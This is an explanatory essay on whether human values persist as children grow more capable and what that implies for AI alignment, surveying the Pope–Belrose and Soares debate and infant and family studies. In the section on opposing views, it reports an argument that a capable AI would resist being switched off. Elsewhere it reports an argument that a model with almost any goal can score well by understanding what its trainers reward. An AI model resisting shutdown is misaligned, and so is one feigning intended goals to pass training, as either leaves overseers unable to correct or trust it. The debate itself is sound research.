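# Whether human values stay stable as children grow more capable, and what that shows about AI

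## The argument from childhood, premise by premise

The argument from childhood concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Children come to care about fairness or other people's feelings while they are small and can do little, and many of them still care about those things as adults who can run companies and plan decades ahead. Some researchers who are optimistic about AI infer that a system trained to have good values while it is weak could keep them as it grows stronger.

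In this debate, a value is a lasting disposition to care about something for its own sake, one that guides choices across situations. Capability is the ability to predict, plan and bring about outcomes, whatever the aim. The optimists are answering the worry that an AI's capability could keep growing while the good values it learned in easier circumstances stop guiding what it does.

### Who makes the argument

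In 2023 two machine-learning researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, published the essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Part of their case is that parents cannot observe or adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on crude tools: role models, and rewards and punishments that work through the child's inborn drives. Pope and Belrose find it striking how well these methods work, since most people take up the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. They also call the results "highly imperfect", because many people are selfish when they can get away with it, cultural norms change, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents tell them just to be rebellious. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their passage on parents at length before disputing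 it.

Pope and Belrose then reason from children to AI. In a line quoted by the critical reply *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they say that raising a child seems much harder than training a friendly AI, because developers have far better access to what they are shaping. They also argue that because almost everyone in a society shares its basic values, those values must be simple enough for a child to learn within a few years, whereas science can become far more complicated because specialists divide the work. They conclude that an AI should learn morality early and should then want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

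Alex Turner and Pope had made a broader case in 2022. They argued that human development is neglected evidence about alignment, because some real mechanism must lead people to value things in the world. A person's genes don't describe their particular family, yet crude inborn rewards plus experience usually produce someone who loves that family. This idea grew into a research program called shard theory, which pictures values as a collection of desires that different situations activate. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduces an interview with Pope (2023) by describing shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

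People outside that circle have also drawn the comparison. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested looking to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers for help with the alignment problem. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, has compared her task to raising a gifted six-year-old.

### What AI training consists of

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The network learns grammar, facts, programming and a great deal about how people discuss right and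 wrong, and the resulting model can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using written examples of good answers, ratings, and rewards for completing tasks correctly. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Byrnes thinks that most of a finished model's inclinations still come from pretraining.

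Why treat any of this as similar to growing up? Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, gives several reasons, all of them directed against the rival comparison with evolution. Gradient descent acts directly on the network that does the thinking, much as learning within a lifetime acts directly on the brain. Evolution could only alter genes, which set up a learning process, which in turn produced a mind. Brains and large networks both have huge numbers of adjustable parts, and the genome has few. Billions of people have grown up, each with slightly different inborn rewards and surroundings, while the human species evolved once. Pope even put rough weights on the evidence about how a mind's values relate to what its training rewarded: about 60 percent for human learning, 4 percent for evolution, and 36 percent for everything else, from economics to machine-learning results. (He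 later added a note that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards machine-learning results, so he came to lean on childhood less than these figures suggest.)

The most relevant claim in the same post is that a person who plainly loves dogs, if given great power over the future, would be very unlikely to erase dogs from existence. Pope concedes that a lot depends on which person you pick, and that many people would seriously harm themselves by recklessly tinkering with their own minds. He argues only that greater capability does not by itself make someone's values unrecognizable.

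### The five premises

Each of these writers leans on a different step. Assembled, the argument runs as follows.

1. Children come to hold values early, while they can still do little.
2. They need little moral feedback to get there, meaning responses from other people that mark an act as right or wrong, such as praise, a reprimand or an explanation.
3. Their capability then grows greatly.
4. Their values persist through that growth and guide their choices in new situations, including situations that only their greater ability opens up.
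5. AI training is similar to childhood in the respects that make all this happen.

If all five premises hold, an AI system that acquires good values early in its training, from a modest amount of feedback, should keep acting on them when it is far more capable.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Nobody doubts that a thirty-year-old can do more than a toddler, though people dispute whether that growth resembles an AI's growth past human ability. The claim about feedback could be false without weakening the argument much. If parents turned out to correct their children thousands of times a year, a developer could reply that post-training can supply more ratings than that. A more serious problem is that children may need little feedback because most of what they learn comes from evolved drives, and a machine without those drives would have a different starting point.

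The argument from childhood depends most on the claim that values persist, which means both that they last and that they extend to new situations. A value can last without extending. Someone brought up to be honest with friends may stay honest with them for life and never feel that honesty has much to do with a tax return. The argument requires a lot of value generalization, which is the extent to which values learned in one range of situations go on guiding choices in others.

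It also matters which values persist. Pope observes that people generally do not try to activate their own reward circuitry. Most would not press a button that flooded their brain with reward but killed a beloved relative. Most of us are glad that such values persist, but they differ from what the learning process was rewarding, and Pope says he is not claiming that humans show alignment to be easy. An AI that held just as firmly to values its developers never intended would satisfy the persistence premise and still be a disaster.

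### The opposing claim

Nate Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, holds nearly the opposite view, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, and for a long time hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough. Then people became smart enough to understand reproduction, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and kept eating for pleasure. Soares expects AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes capable far outside the situations it was trained on and, at the same time, stops behaving as intended.

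The analogy rests on an argument that a system can start almost anywhere and still become competent, because many different tasks, all set in one orderly world, teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. But a competent system could have many different aims, and Soares sees no comparable force that draws them towards those of its developers. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes a version from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at goals that looked fine in training and differ from the intended ones elsewhere. Soares adds that growing competence can wear away good habits. A developer may train a system to accept being switched off, but a system that plans well will notice that being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal.

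Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answers the analogy by arguing that the human leap happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die, and each generation leaves only a slight change in the mix of genes. Humans escaped this bottleneck by passing on what they learned. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump. This is a good reply to the example but a weaker one to the underlying argument, because the asymmetry between beliefs and goals, if it is real, would hold for any learner.

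Beren Millidge, whose 2024 post Byrnes lists among the main contributions to the dispute, rejects the asymmetry itself and argues that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Most of his reasons concern machines and computation. Judging an outcome is generally easier than producing it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The scoring models in RLHF can be small attachments to a large network and still work. People also write a great deal about what they value, which gives a model ample material to learn from. Another of his reasons is that children develop judgment before they develop the ability to act on it. He says young children are very good at knowing what they want and noticing when they aren't getting it, even in situations new to them, but much worse at bringing it about.

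### Understanding a value and holding it

A four-year-old might be able to recite the rule that everyone gets a turn with the toy truck, and say that a boy in a picture book who keeps all the cookies is being mean. She might even extend the rule to a case nobody taught her, such as turns at the window seat, but still hang on to the truck when another child reaches for it.

This girl understands the value of sharing but shows no sign of holding it. Millidge's observation applies to her, since she can judge outcomes better than she can bring them about, and her judgment generalizes to new cases. But she still wants the truck. So the observation may establish that understanding comes before capability while leaving open whether that understanding affects what she does. To learn whether she holds the value, someone would have to watch her when sharing means giving up something she wants, preferably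 when she thinks no adult is looking.

Research on children's values raises the same difficulty. The review *The Development of Values in Middle Childhood* defines values as abstract motivational goals and reports that children can have a meaningful understanding of them as early as age 5. This only partly supports the claim that values come early, because the finding concerns only what children understand. The review adds that most research on how values develop has focused on adolescence, and that psychologists know too little about the years in between. Children grow much more capable during those years.

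Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, made this distinction his main complaint about Pope and Belrose's section on values. He wrote that it was never in dispute that an AI will be able to figure out what humans want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. He said that he and Belrose were claiming that human values are easy for a network to learn and also easy to connect to its decisions, compared with other things it might base those decisions on. If so, a system gaining capability would become aligned before it could destroy civilization.

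That claim is about caring, so it doesn't confuse caring with knowledge. But it needs its own evidence, and showing that a concept is easy to learn is not enough. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that a system with almost any goal can score well in training if it understands what the trainers reward, so high scores give gradient descent little basis for favoring one goal over another. Language models illustrate the gap between understanding a value and holding it, since a pretrained model that can explain why theft is wrong can also write convincing dialogue for a thief.

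Soares had said in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. That is reasonable given the distinction, but it has a drawback, which he admits. He thinks most of the evidence that could give advance warning is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. Behavior under temptation is better evidence than answers for both models and four-year-olds, and people on either side should be willing to learn from it.

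### What can happen and what usually happens

A single person who learned kindness at five and still acted on it after acquiring great power would prove that values can survive a large increase in capability. But one case would not show how likely this is. Estimating that requires a base rate, which is the share of people who keep a value and act on it, among all those who acquire it and then become much more capable.

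Turner and Pope's research program needs only a few examples of caring people, because it aims to find the mechanism that makes some people care about others and then build on it. Defenders of the approach point out that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight led to aircraft that can. They are also encouraged by how much people differ. Picking the most caring person out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of selection (each bit halves the pool, and 2 to the tenth power is 1,024), which is very little search for such a visible improvement.

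Soares makes a claim about what happens by default, which a handful of admirable people can't refute. To show that AI systems will probably keep their values, the argument from childhood needs a high base rate of success. Suppose for illustration that 95 of every 100 upbringings succeed. If developers trained ten powerful systems with the same odds and independent outcomes, the chance that all ten turned out well would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Real systems would share data and methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together and the figure would change. But a society of roughly equal adults can absorb a failure rate that might be intolerable in something much more powerful than they are.

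Pope and Belrose concede that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. If so, the record of child-rearing can hardly support an estimate of 1 percent on its own. They make up the difference by arguing that developers have better tools than parents do. That may be right, but it strains the similarity premise, because the argument now needs AI training to resemble childhood where childhood succeeds and to differ from it where childhood fails. Anyone making this argument has to identify where the two are alike and where they differ, and explain why.

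Soares's side has a similar problem. Evolution produced one species that reflects on its own goals, and that single case shows only that a mind can drift from what shaped it. To claim that this happens "by default", he has to rely on the argument about what influences a learner, which no count of cases supports so far.

### Which studies test which premise

| Premise | Studies that bear on it | A result that would count against it |
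|---|---|---|
| Values come early | Experiments with infants and young children, above all those in which helping or sharing costs the child something | Young children can state a norm but follow it only for reward or under supervision |
| Little feedback is needed | Recordings of family life; twin, adoption and deprivation studies | Parents correct children constantly, and values fail to form where they do not |
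| Capability grows greatly | Comparisons of growing up with a jump to superhuman ability | The growth that matters for AI is of a kind no child goes through |
| Values persist and guide new choices | Long-term studies of the same people; studies of conduct without sanctions; studies of moral reasoning | Values shift with age, conduct worsens when nobody can punish it, or cleverer people mainly find better excuses |
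| AI training is similar | Comparisons of training with childhood; clinical cases in which people lack ordinary emotional responses; experiments that give a model a value and then train it further | Values depend on human equipment that models lack, or later training easily removes them |

The claim that values persist is the hardest to test. A questionnaire given at 15 and again at 40 records what people say they value, which may reflect what they have learned to say more than how they act. Observing their behavior helps, but adults live among employers, neighbors and police, and could keep behaving well in front of them long after losing the values that once motivated it. The claim about feedback is much easier to check, at least in part, because a researcher can leave a recorder running in a home and count how often a child receives feedback.

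## Recordings of family life: how much moral feedback children receive

Psychologists have observed families at home for more than half a century and found that parents often interfere with what their children do. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) followed 26 families in the western United States. An observer filmed each family for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old and returned to most of them at 19 and 24 months. The observer logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticized what the child had done. The analysis covered 1,861 such occasions over 72 visits, or 10.3 an hour.

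Only 120 of them, 6.4 percent, concerned the child hurting someone. More than half were about mess and inconvenience, such as spilled food, and most of the rest were about the child's own safety. Quarrels over property made up about 3 percent of what the observers logged, and Dahl left them out of the main analysis. So these mothers stepped in about every six minutes, but they did so over hitting, biting or kicking only about once every hour and a half. (In 17 percent of those cases the victim was a pet.)

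Mothers took these rarer offenses more seriously. After a child hurt someone, 90 percent of the mothers' orders were direct, such as "don't hit your brother", compared with about 75 percent after other offenses. If the child got upset, mothers comforted the child or otherwise softened their response in 8 percent of the cases involving harm and 51 percent of those involving mess. Danger doesn't explain the difference, because the average safety offense threatened a worse injury than the average blow. Dahl suggests that mothers insist partly because the child has few other ways to learn not to hurt people. A toddler who falls off a couch finds out at once why climbing it was a bad idea, but one who bites his sister feels no pain himself and depends on other people to show him what was wrong.

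### Why the rates differ

Hoffman (2000), in *From Discipline to Internalization*, uses the term "discipline encounter" for a parent's attempt to change a child's behavior against the child's will. He argues that these encounters, especially the ones over harm, are where children begin to feel guilt and to internalize norms, which means coming to follow them for their own sake. He is also usually cited for the estimate that parents of children between two and ten try to change their child's behavior about every six to nine minutes.

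That is close to Dahl's rate, but it seems high for a nine-year-old. It is probably based partly on *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old* (Minton, Kagan and Levine, 1971). The researchers watched 90 firstborn white children at home, twice each, at 27 months, and mostly saw mothers prohibiting mild misdeeds. Those observations can support a rate for two-year-olds, but not for schoolchildren. It is also unclear whether the rate counts whole encounters or single attempts. In Hoffman's own observations of preschoolers, the average encounter took two or three attempts (one took 17). If the six to nine minutes separate single attempts, whole encounters come only every 12 to 27 minutes.

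Other counts are much higher. In the 15 homes Bailey visited for *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, mothers of children about 14 months old gave a command every two minutes on average. That is three times Dahl's rate at about the same age, probably because Bailey counted every kind of command, including instructions to do something harmless. A 2008 study by Deborah Laible and colleagues counted conflicts between 60 mothers and their children. According to HealthDay's *Mother-Child Bond Affects Quality of Conflict Resolution*, the researchers watched each pair for 50 minutes in a laboratory when the child was 30 months old and for 90 minutes at home at 36 months. CBS News reports an average of 20 to 25 conflicts an hour, ranging from 4 to 55 across pairs, and notes that the researchers watched at times when conflict was likely. The hourly rate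 therefore can't be used to estimate the number of conflicts in a whole day.

Judy Dunn and Penny Munn focused more on what family members said to each other in disputes. They observed 43 children at home at 18, 24 and 36 months and found children giving their own justifications during that period. A child in an argument gets moral feedback and also tries out moral reasons on someone who answers back, so counting reprimands leaves out the child's side of the exchange.

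### Whose homes

Nearly all these children were American, and many of their parents were well educated. In Dahl's sample, 77 percent of caregivers had a college degree, and every child had an older sibling under eight, which probably raises the number of fights. Minton and colleagues found that mothers who had not attended college were markedly more prohibitive than those who had, so Dahl's rate could be lower than the rate for the United States as a whole. In *discipline in context*, a report on 100 New Zealand families, parents kept three-day diaries of disciplinary events with children under five. The study adds another country but little variety in how children are brought up.

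Dahl mentions one exception in passing. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit families, noted that they rarely corrected very young children explicitly. Other researchers have described adults indulging small children among the Aka of central Africa and in Sinhala-speaking families in Sri Lanka. If those children grow up to care about others as much as American children do, then children don't need ten interventions an hour, and the premise that they need little feedback becomes more plausible. But nobody has counted feedback in those families the way Dahl did in the homes he studied, and adults who don't scold may still convey disapproval by teasing or showing disappointment.

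### From an hourly rate to a childhood

Hoffman's estimate comes to roughly 7 to 10 attempts an hour. A two-year-old may spend most of the day with a parent and a nine-year-old only the mornings and evenings, so this calculation assumes an average of six waking hours a day together. At 8 attempts an hour, that makes 48 a day and about 140,000 over the eight years from the second birthday to the tenth.

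Only some of these attempts concern harm, fairness or property. In the homes Dahl studied, about 6.4 percent concerned harm and about 3 percent concerned property. Dahl had no category for fairness, which probably doesn't come up much with a one-year-old. Applying 9.4 percent to the total gives about 13,000 corrections, or between four and five a day.

The share is the least reliable number in this estimate, because it comes from children of about two and under. Toddlers' disputes are mostly about who gets to hold something, while arguments about rules and beliefs become more common later. If fairness and older children's quarrels doubled the share, the total would be about 26,000. The total would also fall to about 7,000 with four hours a day together and an attempt every nine minutes, or rise to about 27,000 with ten hours and an attempt every six minutes.

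What counts as feedback affects the total at least as much. The table starts from 13,000, and its last three rows use invented rates only to show how much the total can change.

| What counts as moral feedback | Occasions between ages 2 and 10 |
|---|---|
| Only corrections about harm or property that come with an explanation (41 percent, as in Dahl's homes) | 5,400 |
| All parental corrections about harm or property | 13,000 |
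| The same, plus three reactions a day from siblings or classmates | 22,000 |
| The same again, plus one story or conversation a day with a moral point | 25,000 |
| The same again, plus ten reactions a day that the child merely witnesses | 54,000 |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a family and still differ tenfold in their estimates of how much moral feedback the child gets. None of the rows include praise, because Dahl's observers recorded only objections.

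Children clearly make use of moral talk that isn't a response to anything they did, such as a story about a greedy wolf, though a strict definition of feedback would exclude it. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, searched transcripts of two children's talk at home, between the ages of two and a half and five, for words like "good", "wrong" and "mean". They found 1,333 moral conversations with adults, and the children must have had many more, since such transcripts come from occasional recording sessions. Both children tended to take an active part, talking mostly about what other people did or were like, and often giving or asking for reasons. The two also differed a good deal, so it would be risky to generalise much from them. A larger project by Aida Ramezani and colleagues, described in Medical Xpress' *The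 emergence of moral foundations in children's speech* (2024), traced words for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity through 44 collections of transcripts of English-speaking children, covering the first six years of life.

An experiment that Dahl cites suggests that what children see can change what they learn from a correction. Preschoolers watched someone do something unfamiliar that either hurt a puppet or made a box produce a sound, and then heard an adult forbid it. Children who had seen the puppet hurt thought the action was morally wrong. The others thought it broke only a convention, or no rule at all. Both groups had heard a prohibition, so the difference must have come from seeing the puppet hurt.

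### Whether children know more than anyone teaches them

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that the amount of moral feedback children receive could not explain what they end up knowing about right and wrong. They draw on Noam Chomsky's argument about language, often called the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky argued that children settle on grammatical rules that the sentences they hear do not single out, so they must be born with something that narrows the choice.

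Mikhail (2011), in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, applies this to morality and proposes that ordinary people have a "moral grammar", a largely unconscious system of rules and concepts. His main evidence comes from dilemmas about runaway trolleys. Most people think it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. To judge this way, they have to keep track of goals, means and side effects, but few parents explain the difference between a means and a side effect to their children.

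Susan Dwyer's version concerns younger children. By about three, they treat hitting as a different sort of offense from wearing pajamas to school. They think hitting is wrong because it hurts, and that it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Parents don't spell out this distinction, and they punish both kinds of offense. Children around the world seem to make the same distinction, even though their parents raise them in very different ways. Dwyer concludes that the capacity to make it is innate.

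Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, thinks this is the right kind of argument for her side but that it fails. Parents may not state the distinction, but they act on it. They get angry and demand an apology when a child hurts someone, and they respond more mildly to bad manners. Other children also act on it, laughing at a child who comes to school in pajamas but treating one who starts fights much worse. Some of Prinz's evidence is casual (he describes watching four toddlers at a party), but he also cites research reporting such differences in Japan and India. Dahl's later figures support his case, because they show mothers treating harm differently from mess in the child's second year, before children reliably draw the distinction themselves.

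Prinz then considers the harder question of how children learn not to become axe murderers or embezzlers, since they don't learn this from experience, as they may with bullying. He answers that adults tell children in general terms not to harm others, and that this rule extends to new cases. It extends easily to axe murder, but less obviously to embezzlement, because the child has to understand that changing numbers in a ledger harms somebody. The argument from childhood depends on values extending to cases like embezzlement.

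The most developed reply is statistical. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) rely on the size principle. When two rules both fit the examples, each further example that fits both adds support to the narrower one. Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only causing some harm or also forbids letting it happen, and that the narrow rule covers four kinds of violation and the broad one eight, all equally likely to come up. If the narrow rule is correct, the chance that three examples will be three particular cases of causing harm is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. If the broad rule is correct, it is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. Three such examples therefore support the narrow rule eight times as strongly as the broad one, and five would support it 32 times as strongly. The child can infer the narrow rule without an inborn bias, by sensing that it would be an odd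 coincidence never to hear anyone scolded for letting harm happen if the broad rule were correct.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* presents this as an account of how children could learn from "scant and equivocal evidence". The evidence looks less scant if children receive four or five relevant corrections a day, because three to five clear examples could then arrive within a day or so. The calculation assumes that examples turn up in proportion to the violations a rule covers. But adults may scold children for what they do simply because failures to act are harder to notice. The lack of examples of failures to act would then be weaker evidence about what the rule covers.

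One finding by Nichols and colleagues seemed to favor an innate bias. Participants who saw a single violation, in which someone deliberately caused the outcome, were willing to infer that the rule covered only causing it. An innate bias would explain how they could infer this from so little evidence. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose instead that people have learned what rules are usually like. Someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found that each held a single color needs only one marble from the next bag to guess the rest. Similarly, someone who has encountered hundreds of rules against doing things expects the next one to be of that kind. In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends this approach to other parts of moral learning, including how people come to assume that anything not forbidden is allowed.

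Nativists have good answers to some of this. A statistical learner needs the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong before it can compare rules, and Nichols does not explain where those concepts come from. Showing that children could learn a rule statistically also does not show that they do. Besides the distinction between doing and allowing, adult morality includes principles about self-defense, honest mistakes and careless risks, which nobody has yet derived from samples of parental talk. The philosopher Kim Sterelny takes a position in between. He accepts that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but he holds that adults make it reliable by organizing children's learning environment, and he finds no poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for morality persuasive.

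The argument from childhood depends heavily on who is right. If Mikhail and Dwyer are right, evolution gives children a head start that a machine may lack. If Nichols is right, a good general-purpose learner, human or not, should be able to learn moral distinctions from modest evidence, though it might still not care about the people a rule protects.

### Internal rewards

Byrnes thinks that counting what parents do measures the wrong thing. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he describes a child as a reinforcement learner, meaning one that gradually comes to favor whatever brings reward, and argues that most of the reward comes from inside the child's head. He imagines a child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. The child might get that small internal reward 3,000 times a day, while parents praise the child perhaps a few times.

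He cites no measurements for either number, so both are best read as illustrations. Three thousand a day is about one every 14 seconds over a 12-hour day, which is plausible if single thoughts can be rewarding, but nobody has a way to record them. The home observations give a rough check on the lower number. If "a few" means moral corrections, it agrees with the estimate of four or five a day. It is much too low if it means everything parents do to steer a child, since by the same estimate they try 48 times a day. On these assumptions, internal rewards outnumber parental ones by about 60 to 1, or by more than 600 to 1 if only moral corrections count.

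Byrnes's better arguments don't depend on the ratio. Parents can reward only what they see, so a child who steals money without being caught may be praised for good behavior that evening. Praise may also mean little to the child, or even be unwelcome. An internal reward, by contrast, directly reinforces the thought that produced it and is always rewarding. He also argues that people keep learning as adults and can drop patterns that suited life with their parents, citing studies of heredity and how quickly whole societies change their minds.

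If he is even roughly right, the premise about feedback is true but supports the optimists' case less than it seems to, because a developer who copied only the parents' contribution would leave out most of what trained the child.

### Feedback data for AI

Developers can match the amount of moral feedback that parents give. HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025, has a little over 40,000 examples in which people judged which of two answers from a language model was better. That is about three times the estimate of 13,000 moral corrections in a childhood. The same year, the Chinese company Skywork described a collection of 40 million preference pairs, about 3,000 times the childhood estimate. Language models working under human guidance did much of the labeling.

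A comparison in a dataset like NVIDIA's isn't equivalent to a correction given to a child, though. Most of the comparisons are about whether an answer is correct, clear or useful, often in programming or science, so the share that concerns harm or fairness could easily be smaller than the 9.4 percent estimated for children. Each comparison also ranks two texts that another developer's model may have written, whereas a child is corrected for something the child chose to do, often with a crying sibling in the room, and may already have been corrected for the same thing several times that week.

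On the other hand, a developer can get more out of each judgment. In RLHF the scoring model can grade any number of new answers, so 40,000 human judgments might lead to millions of rewards. A parent's reprimand can also influence a child later, if the child remembers it, but nobody knows how often that happens. Like a parent, who can't see a child's thoughts, the scoring model usually grades an answer without access to the computation that produced it.

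The same kinds of moral feedback have to be counted for the child and the model. If bedtime stories and overheard quarrels count for a six-year-old, a language model's pretraining text counts too, and it contains more apologies, sermons, advice columns and court judgments than anyone could read in a lifetime. By this definition, the widest, the model has had far more moral instruction than the child. But if only responses to the learner's own harmful acts count, which is the narrowest definition, a ten-year-old may still have received more feedback than a model trained on a dataset like NVIDIA's.

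## Experiments with infants and young children: what precedes teaching

Counts of feedback leave out whatever a child has before the first correction. The best-known attempt to find it is an experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Infants watched a wooden climber with large eyes try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it up from below, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. Once the infants lost interest in the scenes, an experimenter offered them the two characters. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Parents don't teach six-month-olds to help strangers, so the result looked like evidence that some sense of good and bad conduct comes before any teaching.

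Reaching for a toy may not reflect a moral judgment, though. The climber bounced when it got to the top, and babies may simply like bouncing. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that infants' choices shifted easily when they saw a different character with the bouncing climber. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bounce with a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the gaze mattered rather than the bounce. Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the experiment, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

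### The large replication

ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant laboratories, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, published the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 gave usable data. About 49 percent of those who saw the social version chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, about 56 percent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Roughly 300 infants saw the social version, which gives a margin of error from about 44 to 55 percent, well below the 93 percent found in 2007.

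It is harder to say why. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that every laboratory used the same method, so nobody can tell whether infants lack the preference or the method fails to bring it out. The pandemic may also have affected the results. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) covering 4,036 infants and many scenarios besides the hill, estimates that 64 percent prefer the kinder character. That is close to the earlier estimate of two in three from Margoni and Surian's *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*. Larger studies found smaller effects, which is a reason to trust the average a little less, although the updated analysis found no sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished.

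Some recent results are much better for Hamlin's side. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants a bear that kept losing its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful one. But the preference was fragile. When one of the rabbits broke its pattern in its last scene, for example by taking the ball after returning it four times, only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit. When the odd act came first, infants showed no sign of a preference. Real parents and siblings are never as consistent as puppets, so an infant who can judge only perfectly consistent characters can't judge much of the behavior they see at home.

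An eleven-month-old has had time to learn that helpful people are pleasant to have around, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues tested five-day-old babies in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. The babies saw two looping films side by side, one of a gray ball pushing another up a slope and one of a ball pushing another down. Fourteen of 18 looked longer at the upward push, for an average of 46 seconds against 30. In a control where the pushed ball never moved by itself, and so looked inanimate, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the main experiment under a preregistered plan, meaning one filed in advance, and again found 14 of 18, but they lost access to the newborns before they could repeat the control.

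An even simpler experiment, with one ball approaching or avoiding another, also gave 14 of 18. These results are surprisingly strong. If newborns had the 64 percent preference that the meta-analysis found in older infants, a group of 18 would do this well about one time in six, and three groups in a row would do so about once in 220 tries. Newborns may respond more strongly than older babies, or looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, but a larger study in another laboratory could easily find a weaker preference.

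Even if the effect is real, it is hard to interpret. McMillan and colleagues note that a longer look could mean interest, surprise or confusion as well as liking, and that infant measures often give different results for the same child on different occasions. That inconsistency makes it very hard to check whether babies who prefer helpers grow into children who help. A baby could also prefer watching kindness without caring about anyone. Newborns' reactions to crying are closer to caring. According to Geraci and colleagues, earlier studies found that newborns get more upset at another newborn's cry than at a recording of their own. This reaction may be an innate drive, an evolved and unlearned source of reward or aversion, since the listener already finds the other baby's distress unpleasant.

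### Toddlers who help

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested whether 24 children, each 18 months old, would help a man who was having trouble with a series of simple tasks. In one scene, he dropped a clothespin while hanging up laundry and tried and failed to reach it. In another, he walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. He neither rewarded nor thanked the children. Twenty-two of them helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had looked at them or said what was wrong. In comparison scenes, where he threw the clothespin down on purpose, the children mostly left it there, so they weren't just picking things up for fun. Three young chimpanzees also handed over objects that a person couldn't reach, but they didn't help with the other kinds of problem.

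Warneken and Tomasello reported in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received nothing. If toddlers helped only because adults had rewarded them, more reward should have produced more help. The review *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-olds could pull a lever that rewarded only themselves or one that also rewarded another child. Most chose to reward both children, whether or not the other child had done the same for them.

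But teaching begins before 18 months. Between 14 and 18 months, a child who spends six hours a day with a parent would be corrected nearly 500 times for hurting others, at the rates Dahl observed in homes. That count excludes encouragement to help, such as thanking a child for fetching a shoe. Dahl and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of such encouragement in *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants*. Praise and prompting about doubled how often infants of 13 and 14 months helped, but made no difference to slightly older ones. So adults may do a good deal to start children helping, even if children soon keep helping without encouragement.

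The help also requires little sacrifice. A toddler only has to take a few steps to hand over a clothespin, and pulling the generous lever means giving up nothing. The argument from childhood depends on children caring enough to give something up.

### Sharing at a cost

Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach (2008) tested whether 229 Swiss children aged three to eight would share sweets. In one version, a child could keep two sweets or give one of them to an absent partner. When the partner was from the child's own playgroup or school, about 9 percent of three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 22 percent at five and six and 45 percent at seven and eight. Children generally favored partners from their own group over outsiders.

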